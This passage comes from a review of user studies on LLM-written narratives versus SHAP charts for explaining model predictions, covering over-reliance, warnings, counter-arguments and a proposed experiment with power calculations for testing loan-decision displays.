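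Whether the additions were sentences or symbols made no reliable difference to how useful people found the answers ($p = 0.87$). Ratings were somewhat higher for symbols when the additions were correct, and higher for sentences when they were faulty. People may therefore object less to a mistake in words, as they apparently did with X-rays, but Łajewska and colleagues treat their comparison of formats as inconclusive. The symbols also showed much less than a SHAP chart does, so readers couldn't use them to check the text.

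### Checking a story against the numbers

One of the 36 data scientists in the XAIstories survey thought it was easier to check a story against the numbers and plots than to write one from scratch. This is plausible for someone who knows how to read SHAP values and has to approve a story before a bank sends it out. It is less relevant to applicants, who may have neither the numbers nor the training to read them.

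The remark is also about effort, and people can do an easy task badly. In Martens and colleagues' survey about mislabelled images, respondents took 68 seconds on average to write an explanation and only five seconds to judge GPT-4's. They were judging whether it was convincing, which doesn't require checking it. To verify the sample loan narrative, readers would have to compare each claim with a table of 20 features. They would have to look up the numbers if they were writing the explanation themselves, but when checking one they can stop as soon as it sounds right.

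People may not use a visual aid to check the text beside it. Chen and colleagues asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Participants saw GPT-4's verdict on each example, which was right 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they followed it in 71 per cent of cases with the verdict alone, 72 per cent with key words highlighted, 77 per cent with a written explanation, and 78 per cent with both. The written explanation increased over-reliance ($p = 0.004$), and there was no sign that highlighting counteracted this. However, GPT-4 produced both the highlighting and the text, so the two could share a mistake. A SHAP chart comes directly from the attribution, so it would not repeat the narrator's errors.

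Software can do much of the comparison before anyone reads the narrative. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model extract the claims from each narrative to compare them with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that uses the same method to list every mismatch in value, direction or rank and then gives the narrator feedback. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. But the agentic system includes only the four most important features, so it could miss a mistake about a minor one, such as the rented house. Van den Bulck and colleagues also checked the values of other features that a narrative mentioned.

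These comparisons treat the attribution as correct. Baer and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. A heatmap showed which part of each curve had supposedly decided its class. For some participants, the heatmap marked exactly the right part. For others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the marked area was correct. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's decisions.

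| Correct part of the marked area | Correct predictions | People who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Predictions were clearly worse when the heatmap was 70 or 55 per cent correct than when it was fully correct, while the result for 85 per cent was inconclusive. Most people in the two lowest groups described a wrong pattern, such as an overall upward trend, rather than reporting that they had found none. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the heatmap was fully correct, so those who rated a faulty one highly had not necessarily understood more.

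## Choosing a display and testing it

A loan officer, a rejected applicant and an auditor checking the model may all see the same loan prediction. They need different things from its explanation, so a designer should identify the reader and the task before comparing formats.

### Who reads the explanation, and for what

A rejected applicant who only wants the main reason needs a sentence or two. An applicant who wants to contest the decision also needs the facts the bank used, such as the loan's length and the type of housing, which the applicant can check. An applicant who asks what to change needs the model's output for a changed application, which SHAP values can't provide.

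A narrator's guess would be risky here. *Show Me How* (2025) studied chatbots that help non-experts explore such changes. Novices seemed inclined to rely on the chatbot too much, while users who knew more about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious. The study did not measure over-reliance directly.

The evidence behind the starting points below is uneven, and a bank should test them on its own readers.

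| Task | Start with | Role of prose |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the main reason | One or two sentences | Can replace the chart |
| Contest the decision | A list of the facts used, in plain words | Explains how to correct them |
| Compare contributions | A bar chart with printed numbers | A one-line caption |
| Decide whether to follow the prediction | The application and any warnings | Gives reasons against as well as for |
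| Find mistakes in a narrative | The narrative beside the chart | Contains the claims to check |

### Text beside a SHAP chart

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that adds text written by GPT-4o to a SHAP chart. Developers can supply readable feature names, units, the model's purpose, the language and the reader's level of expertise. The prompt also defines the chart's symbols, because ChatGPT sometimes confused the model's average prediction with its prediction for the patient. Each request takes about 15 seconds and costs about 1.7 US cents.

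The researchers tried the package on a model that predicts liver disease. Five lay people and two doctors rated three displays from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were.

| | SHAP chart alone | With generic text | With contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Most of the lay people's gain came from having any text at all. Even with the contextual text, their average was only slightly above the middle of the scale. The doctors could already read the chart and wanted the text to be short. The study had seven participants and no comprehension test, so it can only provide ideas for a larger one. The package can also put readable feature names in the chart, so better labels may explain some of the improvement.

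These ratings would miss unsupported claims in an explanation. One sample text describes a patient's high level of a liver enzyme as "possibly due to alcohol use", although the data contain only laboratory results and demographic details, and nothing in the SHAP values supports the claim. A patient could reasonably object to it.

Text may be most useful beside a difficult chart. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, perceived understanding rose most for the two images that people had felt they understood least: the circuit-board heatmap and a *beeswarm plot*, which shows the SHAP values of a whole dataset as coloured dots. A simpler chart might have helped as well.

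*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Crisan and colleagues showed ten people a LIME chart with a language model's summary. The summary made the explanation sound more plausible but did not make it more transparent. Some people accepted it at face value, and others dismissed it when it clashed with what they already believed about the data.

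*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. The 39 nurses and physicians saw attribution scores, changes to the patient's data that would lower the predicted risk, and if-then rules in words. Attribution scores had the strongest effects on their trust, their perceived understanding and their views about which features mattered. Nearly half wanted to see several kinds together, and most preferred concise versions. But the model rated all five patients as high-risk, and an experienced clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so the study can't show which explanation would help someone reject a false alarm.

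### Fair and biased models in text and in bars

The format can also affect which model people choose. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,326 people choose between pairs of investment models. In each pair, one model paid men and women the same return, while the other favoured one gender but paid more on average. For example, a fair model might return 50 per cent to everyone, and the other 40 per cent to men and 80 per cent to women. Some participants saw the returns as bars, and others read them in sentences.

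People chose the fair model 49.8 per cent of the time with text and 34.8 per cent with bars. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to calculate the gap between men and women, while bars draw attention to the largest return. The fair model earned less on average, so choosing it can't be counted as the correct answer. The displays showed past returns, so the result doesn't transfer directly to SHAP values.

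A second experiment, with 410 people, used eight wordings and four bar designs but only two degrees of bias. This time people chose the fair model slightly more often with bars (42.7 per cent) than with text (41.0 per cent). Gaba and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments, because the first covered a much wider range of returns. Even so, the advantage of text seems to depend on which models people are comparing.

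The reversal may be due to chance, despite a reported $p$-value below 0.001. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the answers for each combination of display, gender and returns, and their test treated the resulting 9,600 percentages as separate observations. Drawing more resamples would therefore lower the $p$-value even if the number of participants stayed the same.

### Replacing the chart, joining it or waiting for a click

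Prose can replace the chart when readers need only the main reason and software has already checked the narrative against the SHAP table. Readers who have to check the narrative themselves need the chart too.

Showing both prose and a chart is not always safer. In the X-ray study, people with text and a heatmap made fewer errors on wrong advice than people with text alone, but in the dog-breed study, adding prose to a heatmap made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. A designer who combines the formats should at least make them easy to compare by listing the features in the same order and using the same names. Each sentence could also link to its row in the SHAP table. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but a link to a SHAP value only helps readers check the narration, not the prediction.

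Showing the prose only when users ask for it keeps the screen short, which suits experts such as the doctors in the ContextualSHAP study. However, people who already trust a wrong prediction have little reason to click to open it. A bank could reasonably hide background explanations behind a button, but it should always display warnings and reasons to doubt the prediction.

### Text that argues against the prediction

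Suh and colleagues propose that language models should challenge an explanation instead of just translating it. They list seven strategies for prompting a model to play devil's advocate. For instance, the model might point out that LIME and SHAP rank the features differently, or that SHAP assumes the features are independent. This is a position paper, and they say the strategies still need testing.

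Some of Suh and colleagues' sample prompts require facts that an attribution doesn't contain. One example states that the decision would flip if a feature were 10 per cent lower. A narrator can check this only if it can run the model. Otherwise, its objection may be as made up as the reasons it is supposed to challenge. They also suggest raising the language model's *temperature* setting, which makes its output more varied. That would produce more alternative stories but no evidence for any of them.

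Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested counter-arguments on lay people and doctors. GPT-4o wrote the counter-arguments, each with one or two reasons why a simulated AI's answer might be wrong. Lay people answered school science questions (30 people per group), and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms (20 per group). Each participant answered 30 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

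Some participants saw a counter-argument every time, while others saw one only when their last trust rating was above 8. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of cases in which people first chose a different answer from the AI's, then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Compared with showing no counter-arguments, showing them only when trust was high reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent and improved final accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Showing them every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none.

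The researchers also tested the opposite remedy, showing people with low trust text that supported the AI's answer. This made them less likely to reject right answers, but showing supporting text every time lowered the doctors' accuracy.

A bank would struggle to copy this design. Participants rated their trust after every question, and the researchers could not accurately predict from behaviour alone when trust was high or low. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays. The text may have caused only part of the effect. With supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision. If the same wait applied to counter-arguments, it may have contributed, because a ten-second pause without any text also reduced over-reliance on the science questions when trust was high.

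### Warnings about unusual inputs

In the electricity study, language models that also read a narrative flagged only half as many of the forecasts with extreme inputs. One remedy is to check the inputs before the narrator writes and to show any warning above the prose. For a loan, the warning might read: "This applicant's income is higher than any in the data used to build the model. The prediction may be unreliable." Ordinary software can make this comparison, so the warning doesn't depend on the narrator. But checking one feature at a time would miss odd combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of work experience.

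In a third experiment, Gaba and colleagues found that a short warning can strongly affect people. They showed 209 people bar charts of a fair and a biased investment model. Some charts had the sentence "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above either the biased model or the fair one.

| | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|
| No warning | 38.0% |
| Warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| Warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

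The false warning put people off the fair model even though its bar chart showed equal returns for men and women, so readers may follow a warning without checking it against the chart. If a bank's system often gives false warnings, the bank's officers could reject good predictions or learn to ignore the warnings.

General disclaimers, such as a footer saying that AI can make mistakes, are probably less useful than a warning that names an unusual income, which gives an officer something to investigate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which information about the weaknesses of AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

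### Asking for the reader's own judgment first

Another remedy is to have the officer assess the applicant before seeing the model's prediction. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Suh and colleagues report that in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing led to more correct decisions when the AI was wrong, but participants liked these designs least. A bank that chose its display by satisfaction ratings would probably reject these designs.

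Judging first does not remove over-reliance. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered before seeing the AI's answer. Yet when doctors trusted the AI highly, they switched to 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Many participants in He and colleagues' loan study also gave up right answers after deciding first. However, recording the first judgment lets a bank see when the model's advice changes an officer's mind, and later whether the change was an improvement.

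### A test for a new display

A fair test gives the chart and the narrative the same features, values, contributions and averages. In a cancer study by Rago and colleagues, people at first seemed to understand and trust Occlusion-1 explanations more than SHAP explanations. But when the researchers analyzed the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1 separately, only the text version did better than the SHAP chart. If they had tested only the text version, they might have credited the attribution method with an advantage that came from the format.

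The chart compared with the prose should also be well designed. In the housing study, bar charts were at least as easy to read as force plots. The chart needs plain labels, printed contributions and a one-sentence caption. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also wanted reference lines for normal values, and a loan chart could show the average applicant's savings in the same way.

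Five groups are enough to separate the main effects. Everyone sees the application and the model's prediction.

| Group | Additional display |
|---|---|
| Advice only | None |
| Chart | Bar chart |
| Narrative | Narrative |
| Both | Bar chart and narrative |
| Placebo | Bar chart and an equally long text that would fit any applicant |

Comparing the narrative group with the chart group shows whether prose can replace the chart. Comparing the placebo group with the chart group shows the effect of adding any text, and comparing it with the combined group shows whether the text's relevance matters. A bank that plans to drop the chart should also test the placebo text on its own.

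In the first part, participants decide on 16 past applications whose outcomes the bank knows. In the two groups that read narratives, some of the narratives contain a single planted error.

| | Faithful narrative | Faulty narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 8 cases | 2 cases |
| Prediction wrong | 4 cases | 2 cases |

Researchers should vary which applications get the faulty version, so that the effect of an error isn't confused with the difficulty of one case. They shouldn't tell participants about the errors yet, because people read differently when they are looking for mistakes. In the second part, researchers tell these two groups that some narratives contain mistakes. The participants then read eight new narratives, four of them faulty, and point out any errors.

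The results need separate scores:

- *Preference:* which display people would choose, after they have seen both formats at the end.
- *Comprehension:* answers to questions that the attribution can settle, such as whether unemployment or low savings contributed more.
- *Reliance:* how often people follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones, reported separately, much as Cohen and colleagues do in their logic study.
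- *Detection:* the share of faulty narratives in which people find the error, and the share of sound narratives that they flag by mistake.

This test contains more wrong predictions than most banks would tolerate, so its overall accuracy says little about daily use. Suppose people follow 85 per cent of right predictions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. They would make 68 per cent of the test decisions correctly. If the bank's model is right 90 per cent of the time, the same behaviour gives

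$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.805$$

or about 81 per cent. Officers may also become less careful when errors are rare, so a pilot at the bank should follow the experiment.

### How many participants the test needs

Suppose people find 35 per cent of planted errors with the narrative alone, and the designer hopes that adding a chart will raise this to 50 per cent. A study with 80 per cent *power* has an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference if it exists. With a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and one judgment per person, each group needs

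$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.65)}{(0.50 - 0.35)^2} \approx 167$$

people, or 334 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. Halving the difference to be detected would roughly quadruple the number of people. If the researchers plan three comparisons and divide the significance level by three to allow for this, each group needs about 223.

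Asking each person to judge several faulty narratives reduces the number, though by less than it might seem, because a careful reader tends to be careful every time. If $m$ is the number of judgments per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's judgments, the requirement becomes

$$n_m = n \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

With four faulty narratives and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 67 people. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 105.

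This calculation leaves out false flags. If people flag 10 per cent of sound narratives without the chart and about 18.5 per cent with it, $d'$ is the same in both groups despite the extra detections. Detecting a difference in $d'$ requires more people, because the study must also estimate the rate of false flags.

### Signs of a weak study

Some weaknesses are easy to spot in a paper's methods section:

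- Nobody saw a competing display. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, nine of the 12 cardiologists said that they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, but they had seen only the combined reports.
- The sample is very small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 evaluations of medical systems and finds that most assessed explanations in small studies with clinicians.
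- Participants only rated how helpful the explanation was. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, these ratings had almost no correlation with how much a person's perceived understanding (−0.01) or trust (0.10) had risen.
- The researchers count higher trust as a success without asking whether the model deserves it. For the biased loan model in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, lower trust was a sign that people had understood.
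- The paper reports only overall reliance. Marusich and colleagues could explain why more reliance did not improve accuracy only after they had separated right predictions from wrong ones.
- Language models took the place of readers. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), they rated text with a plot above text alone on all eight criteria, but this doesn't show that people would benefit from the plot. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to reproduce a human experiment on reliance with language models. On one of its two tasks, the models were already so accurate without advice that the researchers moved the results to an appendix.
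- Many participants may not have been paying attention. Only 75 of Truss and colleagues' 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks. The researchers repeated the analysis with those 75 and found similar gains, a check that other studies should also report.
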